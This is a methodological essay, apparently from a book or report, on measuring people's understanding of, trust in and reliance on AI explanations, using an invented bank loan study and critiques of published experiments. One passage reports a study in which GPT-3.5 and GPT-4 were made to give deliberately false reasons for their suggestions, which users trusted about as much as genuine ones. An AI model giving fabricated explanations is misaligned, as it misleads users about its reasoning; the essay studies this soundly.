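The test had eight questions. In six of them, participants chose which of five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%, contained the model's estimate for a borrower. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Someone who guessed would get 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.87 questions right. The crowd workers averaged 2.66, which sounds like a third of full marks but is much less after a correction for guessing:

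$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing}}{\text{maximum} - \text{guessing}} = \frac{2.66 - 1.87}{8 - 1.87} \approx 0.13$$

They scored about 13% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The moderated participants averaged 2.85 correct answers, or 16% of the way.

This scoring is harsh, because an answer in the neighbouring range counts as completely wrong. On average, the crowd workers' answers were 1.22 ranges away from the correct one, compared with 1.7 for guessing, which makes them 28% closer. The workers had learned something about the model, but much less than a rating of 4.75 suggests. Chromik and colleagues had told them that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features.

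The think-aloud sessions suggest what went wrong. SHAP values explain one borrower at a time, so people had to work out general rules themselves. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk. Such rules often left out another feature that mattered, such as gender. Participants also tended to assume that an effect would continue in the same direction, for instance that each additional dependant would change the risk in the same way. Some called the AI illogical when it didn't.

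The experiment is good evidence that people overestimated their understanding, but weaker evidence about the effect of SHAP explanations. Every crowd worker saw the estimates without explanations first and then with them, so the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may partly reflect extra time with the model or the chance to invent borrowers. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the scores can't show whether the explanations improved actual understanding.

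The final drop in ratings also has more than one possible explanation, since participants may have been reacting to a disappointing score. They learned how many of the eight loan requests they had predicted "like the AI", without a correction for guessing. Even crowd workers with five correct answers lowered their ratings on average, although five is about halfway between the score expected from guessing and a perfect score. A bank that shows people their scores should also tell them what score to expect from guessing.

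Only the moderated participants lowered their self-ratings significantly after writing their own explanation. They spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 for the crowd workers, so they may have thought harder about what they didn't know. But Chromik and colleagues also recruited the two groups differently, and only the moderated participants had someone watching them. Researchers running online studies can't rely on a writing task to correct people's self-ratings.

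Chromik and colleagues did not test experts, and they note that physicians or risk managers might reason very differently. AI expertise doesn't guarantee a careful reading, though. They cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

### Reading more than an explanation states

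People can understand everything an explanation states and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease:

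- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change with two of the features
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the answer for one statement but not for the other, which only sounded relevant. For example, the importance chart showed that a model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. A participant who agreed that higher values raised it had inferred more than the chart showed.

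| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures follow from Xuan and colleagues' published regression.) Participants found the map and the importance chart easiest to understand, and they did best on questions about what these two stated. They did worse than chance, which was one in three, on questions about what these two left open.

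"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Some may have misread the explanations, while others may have assumed that a survey question must have an answer. Background knowledge could also have misled them, since most people have heard that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. A doctor might be even more tempted to rely on what they know about the disease. The bank could reduce these problems by including a practice question whose answer is "cannot infer" and some statements that contradict common sense.

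Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more likely to mislead. Their evidence that people read too much into explanations is strong, but the link with ease is less certain. Participants recognised what was missing significantly more often with the counterfactual than with the other three explanations. One of those three, the model itself, was just as hard to read as the counterfactual, yet participants did not do significantly better at recognising what it left out than they did with the two easy explanations. Participants judged only one statement about missing information per explanation, so the one for the counterfactual may have been easier to judge.

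### Why ratings can fall when people learn

A lower self-rating does not always mean that people have discovered they understood less than they thought. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people rate their understanding relative to the information they know to be available. Someone who has read a newspaper article about a model may feel that they understand it well. After seeing how much more there is to know, they may give themselves a lower rating even though they have learned a lot.

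The study's 43 participants were AI novices, though many worked as job counsellors and so had domain expertise. They read a mock newspaper article about an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. They then answered four questions about a fictional jobseeker, such as whether he could appeal and which of three categories the algorithm would put him in. They could consult 36 printed explanations to find the answers. Twelve people worked alone and 31 in groups.

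Participants rated their understanding on a five-point scale after the article and again after the explanations. Twenty gave the same rating both times, 12 gave a higher one the second time, and 11 gave a lower one. But in the interviews, people said they understood more. One participant who had rated their understanding as good both times said the second "good" was much better informed. Another lowered their rating from 5 to 4 but answered all four questions correctly.

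This account is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Nobody answered the questions before seeing the explanations, so the correct answers don't prove learning. Guessing would yield about 1.7 correct answers out of four. Politeness may also lead people to say they learned something when an interviewer has just spent an hour explaining an algorithm to them.

The same idea could explain part of what Chromik and colleagues found. Along with their test results, participants saw the model's estimate and the SHAP values for each question. Some may have realised only then how strongly the features interacted. They would then have rated their understanding lower even though it had improved. We can't tell whether this happened, because nobody took a second test.

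Schmude and colleagues recommend also asking people how much information they feel they have about the system. The bank could give everyone a short test before and after the explanation, with different but equally difficult questions. At the end, it could also ask borrowers to rate again how well they understood the model at the start. If a borrower first gave herself a 5, later a 4, and now says her first rating should have been a 2, her standard has probably changed. Her test scores would show whether she also learned something.

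### Scoring confidence against correctness

A rating of overall understanding is hard to compare with a test score, because a 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any number of correct answers. Asking participants after each question for the percentage chance that their answer is right is more informative. With two possible answers, the scale should start at 50%, the chance of guessing correctly. Chromik and colleagues used a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Their results show that the crowd workers were more confident than the moderated participants, who did slightly better on the test. However, this scale can't show how overconfident either group was.

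Suppose a borrower and a loan officer each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the bank's model, and both get six right. The borrower is 80% confident in every answer. The officer is 90% confident in her six right answers and 65% confident in her four wrong ones, so her average confidence is also 80%. Both are overconfident by 20 percentage points, the difference between their average confidence (80%) and their accuracy (60%). But the officer has a better idea of which answers to doubt.

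The Brier score captures both aspects. It is the average squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The borrower's score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.28, and the officer's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.65²)/10 ≈ 0.18. The borrower would have scored better, at 0.25, by putting 50% on every answer. Researchers should report overconfidence and accuracy alongside the Brier score, because a person can get a poor score by knowing little or by misjudging what they know.

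Xuan and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. If we read the ratings as percentages, participants were about 8 points overconfident about what the explanations stated (72% confidence, 64% accuracy) and about 39 points overconfident about what the explanations left open (67% confidence, roughly 28% accuracy). For the importance chart and the model itself, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly said they could not draw one, so high confidence would have been a misleading sign of who understood these limits.

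Comparing the confidence of high and low scorers can make the low scorers look overconfident through luck alone. Suppose all the borrowers understand the model equally well, have a 60% chance of getting each question right, and report 60% confidence. On a ten-question test, some will get four right and others eight. The low scorers will look 20 points overconfident and the high scorers 20 points underconfident, though they all judged their chances correctly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this effect, called regression to the mean, accounts for some of the well-known tendency of non-experts to overestimate their skills, and that researchers disagree about how much. A simple remedy is to use half of the questions to sort people into high and low scorers and the other half to measure their overconfidence.

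### Explanations by language models

Explanations from language models are fluent, which may widen the gap between people's confidence and their understanding. The experiment by Truss and colleagues did not test understanding. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured both confidence and accuracy. Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer that GPT-4, now an old model, had given. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

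The volunteers were far more confident with the explanations, but little or no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by roughly 15 of 700 predictions, which could easily be chance. They always predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers changed the question. When they replaced a word like "all" with "some", people were right 82% of the time before seeing any explanation, which left little room for improvement. When they reversed an assumption behind the question, people were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. A test using only one kind of change would have given a very different picture of how well people understood GPT-4.

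The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned that a US programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and one volunteer used this to predict its answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

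Hong and Roth also had language models make the same kind of predictions. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The figures are not fully comparable, because only the models could decline to predict. Still, a developer who tested explanations only on language models could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

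Hong and Roth did not compare novices with experts, but *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested 18 computer science students with varying experience of language models on explanations of a model's internal workings. Students with more experience tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.30 was not significant (p = 0.23). The paper presents this as a sign that its system helped beginners almost catch up. With 18 people, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have made no difference or a large one. A study would need about 85 students to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. It would also need some AI experts, since most of these students described themselves as novices or intermediate users.

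## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so most researchers measure it by asking people. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) discusses a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions. The hypothetical bank has to choose a questionnaire and decide how to add up the answers, and both choices can change the result.

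### Twelve statements, scored in two ways

The most widely used scale consists of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, long before most people had used an AI. Some papers call it the TPA (Trust between People and Automation scale) and others the TIAS (Trust in Automation Scale). People answer from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust. Suppose a loan officer and a borrower in the invented study give these answers about the bank's model:

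| Statement (shortened) | Loan officer | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust: it is deceptive | 3 | 2 |
| Distrust: it behaves in an underhanded way | 3 | 2 |
| Distrust: I am suspicious of it | 7 | 2 |
| Distrust: I am wary of it | 7 | 3 |
| Distrust: its action will do harm | 5 | 2 |
| Trust: I am confident in it | 5 | 3 |
| Trust: it provides security | 4 | 3 |
| Trust: it has integrity | 4 | 4 |
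| Trust: it is dependable | 6 | 3 |
| Trust: it is reliable | 6 | 4 |
| Trust: I can trust it | 5 | 3 |
| Trust: I am familiar with it | 5 | 1 |

To get a single score, the bank subtracts each distrust answer from 8 and then averages all 12 numbers. The officer gets (15 + 35)/12 = 4.17, and the borrower gets the same score, (29 + 21)/12 = 4.17. If the bank averages the trust and distrust answers separately, the officer has 5.0 for both, while the borrower has 3.0 for trust and 2.2 for distrust. The officer may have seen the model do well on routine files and badly on unusual ones. The borrower has hardly seen the model at all and has no strong opinion.

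The last statement is a poor measure of trust because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. McGrath and colleagues found that it correlated much more weakly with the rest of the scale (0.33 to 0.39) than the other statements did. The statement could also distort a comparison of novices and experts if the officers have used similar software before.

The scale is popular more because it is old than because it was developed well. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review, credits the scale with following 6 of 13 good practices. Jian and colleagues did not define trust or report the scale's reliability. They tested single words and later turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

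### Longer and shorter alternatives

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA) has 19 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) credits it with 8 of the 13 practices, including a definition of trust. It has six subscales:

- reliability and competence (6 statements)
- understandability and predictability (4)
- propensity to trust automation in general (3)
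- intentions of the developers (2)
- familiarity with similar systems (2)
- trust in the system (2)

Researchers often add up all 19 answers to the *Trust in Automation Questionnaire (TiA)*, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such scales, accepts the total as a measure of overall trust. But Körber (2017), who wrote the questionnaire, lists the meaning of a total score as a question for future work, and in his theory familiarity influences trust without being part of it. He adds that the English version of his German original still needs validation.

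The total is particularly risky in studies of explanations because it includes the statement "I was able to understand why things happened". If the SHAP chart raised the four understandability answers by one point each and changed nothing else, "trust" would rise by four points. The bank should report the subscales separately.

McGrath and colleagues developed a shorter measure, the S-TIAS, by keeping only Jian's three statements about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In one test, 182 people imagined an AI assistant that had earlier found them either a good phone plan or a bad one. People gave the good assistant 5.22 and the bad one 2.66 on the short scale, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale. Three statements are quick enough to repeat during a task, but none of them concerns distrust. The loan officer would score 5.3 and the borrower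 3.3, but the bank would not learn that the officer is highly suspicious.

A single question, such as the one Truss and colleagues asked after each chart, is even shorter, but its results are hard to compare across studies.

Newer scales target generative AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) separates emotional trust, trust in competence, belief in the AI's benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) tests a three-part scale on 479 people. In one part, "transparency-grounded trust", people say whether they would trust AI tools more if the tools could explain their outputs. This measures a wish for explanations, so someone who distrusts a chatbot because it explains nothing could get the highest score. The bank should therefore not use this part to test whether its chart increased trust.

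### One factor or two

Factor analysis helps researchers find out how many attitudes lie behind a set of answers. It assumes that people's answers correlate because hidden factors influence them. Each statement has a loading, $\lambda$, which is its correlation with its factor. If a single factor lies behind all 12 of Jian's statements, the expected correlation between statements $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

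If trust and distrust are separate factors with a correlation of $\phi$, the expected correlation between a trust statement and a distrust statement is instead

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j \phi$$

Suppose every loading has an absolute value of 0.8. Two trust statements should then have a correlation of 0.64, whether there is one factor or two. A trust statement and a distrust statement should have a correlation of −0.64 if there is one factor, but only −0.45 if there are two factors with $\phi = -0.7$. A confirmatory factor analysis tests which predictions are closer to the observed correlations.

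Scharowski and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,485 Americans. Each person watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one AI behaved well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot correctly said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that the sky is brown. After each video, people filled in Jian's trust scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

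Scharowski and colleagues then compared the two models using three measures of fit:

| Measure | What it shows | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between predicted and real correlations | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | Improvement over assuming unrelated statements | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

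The one-factor model missed all three fit targets. The two-factor model met two and clearly missed the third, so its fit is acceptable at best. Both scores were reliable (alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust), and both differed sharply between good and bad AI. When the chatbot answered correctly, average trust was 4.57 and average distrust was 2.31. When it didn't, trust was 2.00 and distrust was 4.81.

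Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, weaker than the correlation of about −0.95 that led Jian and colleagues to treat the two as opposite ends of one scale. The −0.70 figure overstates how strongly the scores are related, because it combines people who saw a good AI with people who saw a bad one. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the correlation among people who saw the same video was only about −0.46.

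Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the first five statements into a distrust score, without reversing them, and the other seven into a trust score. They strongly advise against combining the two scores. They also want researchers to check the scale in their own data before interpreting the results. With only 120 participants, the bank can't run a dependable factor analysis, so it should follow their other suggestion and share its data for other researchers to pool with their own.

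McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, using written scenarios about other AI systems, but they still average all 12 statements. They argue that the statements must measure something similar because alpha for the whole scale was 0.94. This argument is weak because alpha can be high even when there are two factors. In the example above, with loadings of 0.8 and a correlation of −0.7 between the factors, alpha for all 12 statements would be 0.93.

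Factor analysis can also show that a scale has fewer parts than its theory suggests. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-statement scale meant to cover an AI's benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the study merged them.

### Is distrust more than low trust?

Finding two factors in questionnaire answers doesn't prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) describes both sides of the dispute over whether they are. One side says that people can trust and distrust the same partner at once, as Roosevelt and Stalin did during the Second World War. Someone might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it as a chess player. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust lets people take a risk, whereas distrust makes them protect themselves against it.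 Distrust also comes with stronger emotions.

Critics reply that researchers who claim to measure distrust have only reversed the wording of trust statements. Negative wording alone can create a second factor. Some people overlook the negative word or answer every question alike, and one study found that careless answers from 10% of participants were enough to distort a scale's factors. People with no strong opinion may also mildly agree with both "reliable" and "deceptive". The System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about software, has a similar split between positive and negative statements, but researchers recommended a single score because they saw no theoretical reason to separate the two.

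Jian's scale can't show whether distrust is different from low trust, because all its distrust statements are worded negatively and all its trust statements positively. Scharowski and colleagues point out that trust was more closely related to positive feelings (0.41) than distrust was (−0.17), while distrust was more closely related to negative feelings (0.46) than trust was (−0.32). But the questionnaire about feelings also used positive and negative words, so people who agree more readily with one kind of word could have produced the same pattern.

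A better test would add positive statements about the absence of distrust, such as "The AI is open about what it does". If people's answers to these correlate more strongly with their answers to "The AI is deceptive" than with their answers to the other positive statements, distrust is probably a separate attitude. If the reverse is true, the apparent difference probably comes from the wording. Researchers could also test whether distrust predicts behaviour, such as double-checking advice, better than low trust does. Until then, it makes sense to report both scores, since readers can combine them but can't separate a total.

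### When trust rises after an explanation

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle et al., 2025) reports that explanations increased trust. Its 213 participants adjusted a virtual machine to make soft-boiled eggs, with up to five attempts per egg. An AI recommended initial settings using Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best settings by trying promising ones and learning from the results. Participants cooked three eggs with only the recommended settings, then three more with an added explanation in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The average TiA total rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats did not differ significantly.

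Every participant did the task first without explanations and then with them, so the rise in trust could come from practice. The study is described as a between-subjects experiment, but only the comparison between explanation formats was between subjects.

The subscales suggest that some of it did. Average familiarity with similar systems rose from 2.1 to 2.4, and propensity to trust automation in general rose from 2.8 to 3.0. A bar chart can hardly give people more past experience with similar systems, but three rounds of egg cooking can. Together, these two subscales account for roughly 1.2 of the 2.6 points:

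$$2 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.2$$

The score on the understandability subscale, where an explanation should have the most obvious effect, stayed at 3.3, but the average score for the two statements directly about trust rose from 3.1 to 3.4.

Participants also made a perfect egg 54% of the time in the second half, up from 29% in the first. The explanations included which settings to change and within what range, so participants received better advice as well as reasons. They may have trusted the machine more only because their eggs came out right. A group that never received an explanation would have shown how much trust rises with practice alone. Another group could have received the same ranges without any explanation, to separate the effect of the reasons from that of the advice.

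### When trust stays the same

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people in three separate groups judged whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. One group read explanations of the verdicts, another read explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage showing the AI's certainty. Everyone could open the documents on which the AI had based its verdict. At the end, participants rated ten statements about trust, for a total score between 10 and 50. The groups averaged 33.9, 33.4 and 32.0, in that order.

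Warren and colleagues report no difference between the groups (F = 0.091, p = 0.40), where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. These two numbers don't match. An F of 0.091 would also require a standard deviation of about 27 within each group, which is impossible on a scale from 10 to 50. An F of 0.91 fits both the p-value and the averages, so the reported F probably has a misplaced decimal point.

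The corrected figure implies a standard deviation of about 8.6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.0 to 4.8 points for the difference between verdict explanations and no explanation. Because the interval includes zero, the study gives no good reason to think that the explanations increased trust, but they may have raised it by more than half a standard deviation.

Access to evidence may also have mattered. Almost all participants opened at least one of the documents, so they could judge the AI without its explanations. In interviews and comments, some said they trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the evidence.

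### When a false explanation earns as much trust as a genuine one

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's explanations affected how much 99 people trusted it. Participants imagined they were reporters and read headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old models. Some suggestions came with the model's reasons, some with false reasons the model had made up on purpose, and some with none. After each suggestion, participants rated the statement "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5. The average rating was close to 4, and ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of response (p = 0.60).

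Participants then compared several responses side by side and ranked them by trustworthiness. This time they ranked the false explanations below the genuine ones, but they still ranked a response with false reasons above one in which the model said only that it had thought carefully.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at catching deception when they see one response at a time. This is a reasonable worry, because people normally use chatbots that way. But the ratings were of the assistant and the rankings were of its responses, so someone could dislike one answer without losing trust in the assistant as a whole. The ranking also doesn't prove that participants recognised the false reasons as unfaithful, since those reasons may just have been less convincing. Nobody checked whether the "genuine" reasons were faithful to what the model had done.

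*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that low-fidelity explanations reduced self-reported trust in a model that was right 76% of the time, but high-fidelity explanations did not raise it. Whether people notice a bad explanation probably depends on how nonsensical it looks.

### Trust in what, and with what at stake

Researchers often reword trust scales to suit their study. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so. Even replacing "the system" with "the AI" can change people's answers, because they judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called. Scharowski and colleagues' own results support the version with "the AI" for chatbots and self-driving cars. If the bank wrote "the chart is reliable" instead, it would be measuring trust in the explanation rather than in the model. A loan officer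 who believes that the chart describes the model correctly can distrust the model for that reason. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) found that only 3 of 17 studies with explanations measured trust in the explanation. The bank could ask about both kinds of trust under separate headings.

Trust also requires that people have something to lose. In the videos used by Scharowski and colleagues, the staged car could not hurt the viewers, who rated the risk of the well-behaved chatbot at 8 out of 100. Sharma and colleagues admit that their experiment did not create the uncertainty that their definition of trust requires. Answers in such studies may be closer to a general impression of competence than to trust. The bonus in the invented loan study creates a small stake, but a borrower who loses a few cents has less at stake than an officer who has to answer for a bad loan.

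A rating after one video or headline is also a first impression. Trust changes with experience, and early errors can keep it low, as Nourani and colleagues found with insect experts. The bank could ask the three S-TIAS questions before the first application, after the twelfth and after the last, and add Jian's full scale at the end. Each half of the study contains three errors, so a change between the second and third measurements would not be due to a difference in the number of errors.

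The most common error of interpretation is to count any rise in trust as a success. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, had people choose the more trustworthy of two AI answers, one of which was objectively better, and they did not always choose the better one. A useful explanation should increase trust in a good model and reduce it in a bad one. To test this, the bank would need a second, worse model. Suppose that these are the average trust scores:

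| | Good model | Bad model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Chart A | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Chart B | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Chart A raises trust by half a point whether the model is good or bad. Chart B slightly lowers average trust, but it widens the gap in trust between the two models from 0.2 points to 1.2. A bank that tested only the good model would find the two charts about equally successful, and might choose A.

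## Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

People's answers to a trust questionnaire only roughly predict what they do with an AI's advice. In an experiment by Sun, participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variance. Researchers therefore measure reliance by recording people's decisions. They can summarise the same decisions in several ways, and an explanation that looks useless on one measure can look helpful on another.

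### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. In the invented study, suppose the loan officers who don't see the SHAP chart accept, on average, 15 of the model's 18 right recommendations and 3 of its 6 wrong ones. Their agreement rate is 18/24, or 75%. This rate doesn't show how much the model influenced them, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

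To find out, the bank would have to ask for a decision before showing the advice, and let people revise it afterwards. One officer's decisions might then look like this:

| | Right advice (18) | Wrong advice (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first decision already matched the advice | 12 | 2 |
| She switched to the advice | 3 | 1 |
| She kept a different decision | 3 | 3 |

Her agreement rate is also 75%, but she had already made 14 of those 18 decisions on her own. The switching rate is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. She switched four times, which is 17% of all her decisions, or 40% of the ten on which she first disagreed with the model. A paper that reports a switching rate should specify the denominator.

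In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials (105 of 228) after seeing an AI's suggestion. This rate doesn't show whether they changed to safe or unsafe doses. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Eight reported an agreement rate and eight a switching rate, and Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to both.

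When people give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{advice}}$$

Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, learns that the model says 38%, and settles on 29%. Her weight of advice is (20 − 29)/(20 − 38) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the model, and 1 that she adopted its estimate. The ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. An officer who moves from 37% to 39% gets a score of 2 despite barely changing his mind, so researchers usually leave such cases out. Like the other two measures, the weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the model was right.

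### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates that do take this into account. Both cover only cases where a person's first decision differs from the advice. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes.

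Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they started out wrong and the advice is right. The officer in the table did so in three of six cases, or 50%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they started out right and the advice is wrong. She did so in three of four cases, or 75%. She accepted three wrong recommendations but changed her answer for only one of them.

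Schemmer and colleagues tried the two rates on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the reviews. One group also saw the words that had influenced the AI most, highlighted in the text. Both rates become easier to read as switching rates:

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
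|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% |

Without the highlighting, relative self-reliance was 72% (100 − 28.1). Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to right advice hardly more often than to wrong advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch in either case.

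The highlighting made people switch to right advice more often (p = 0.05) but did not significantly change how often they switched to wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues infer that people did not simply accept more advice of both kinds. The non-significant result is weak support for that, because the published figures are compatible with self-reliance having dropped by as much as ten points. Accuracy is better evidence. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own and the AI only 50% of the time, so switching more often regardless of the advice's quality would have slightly lowered their accuracy. Instead, the advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the group with highlighting and lowered it by 1.6 points in the group without it (p = 0.02).

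Other explanations do increase both kinds of switching. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct AI advice more often (higher relative AI reliance) than people who saw only feature-based ones, but they also switched to wrong advice more often (lower self-reliance) than people who saw no explanation.

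Asking people for a first decision may make them rely on the AI less than users who see its advice straight away, because they may think harder about the case or defend their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure at least once. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have little experience using these measures with domain experts.

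*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports results for both professionals and non-experts. In a dermatology task, professionals corrected an average of 10% of their wrong answers after right advice (relative AI reliance) and kept 85% of their right answers after wrong advice (self-reliance). In an art task, non-experts averaged 31% and 67% on the same measures. The professionals were less likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Because the tasks differed as well as the people, the comparison can't show how much expertise contributed to this difference.

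### Telling right advice from wrong

Two rates can move in opposite directions, which makes it hard to say whether an explanation helped. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines them into one number. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. Sensitivity is

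$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a $d'$ of 0, whether they accept nearly everything or hardly anything. A second number, the criterion, describes the general tendency to accept:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A negative $c$ means that a person leans towards accepting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies both measures to AI advice, concludes that a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Neither measure needs a first decision, so the bank can calculate both from its original design. Suppose these are the average results:

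| Group | Right advice accepted (of 18) | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Agreement | Correct decisions | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers, no chart | 14 | 4 | 75% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Borrowers, chart | 16 | 5 | 88% | 71% | 0.25 |
| Officers, no chart | 15 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.97 |
| Officers, chart | 16 | 2 | 75% | 83% | 1.65 |

For the officers with the chart, $H$ is 16/18 and $F$ is 2/6, so $d'$ is 1.22 − (−0.43) = 1.65. With the chart, the officers became much better at telling right advice from wrong, but the borrowers did not. The officers' agreement rate is the same with and without the chart, so a bank that looked only at agreement would conclude that the chart had no effect on them and made the borrowers rely on the model more.

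The borrowers' decisions still improved, from 67% to 71% correct. The model is right on three quarters of the applications, so accepting more of its advice usually improves accuracy. Accepting all of it would have raised their score to 75%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence that people could distinguish good advice from bad.

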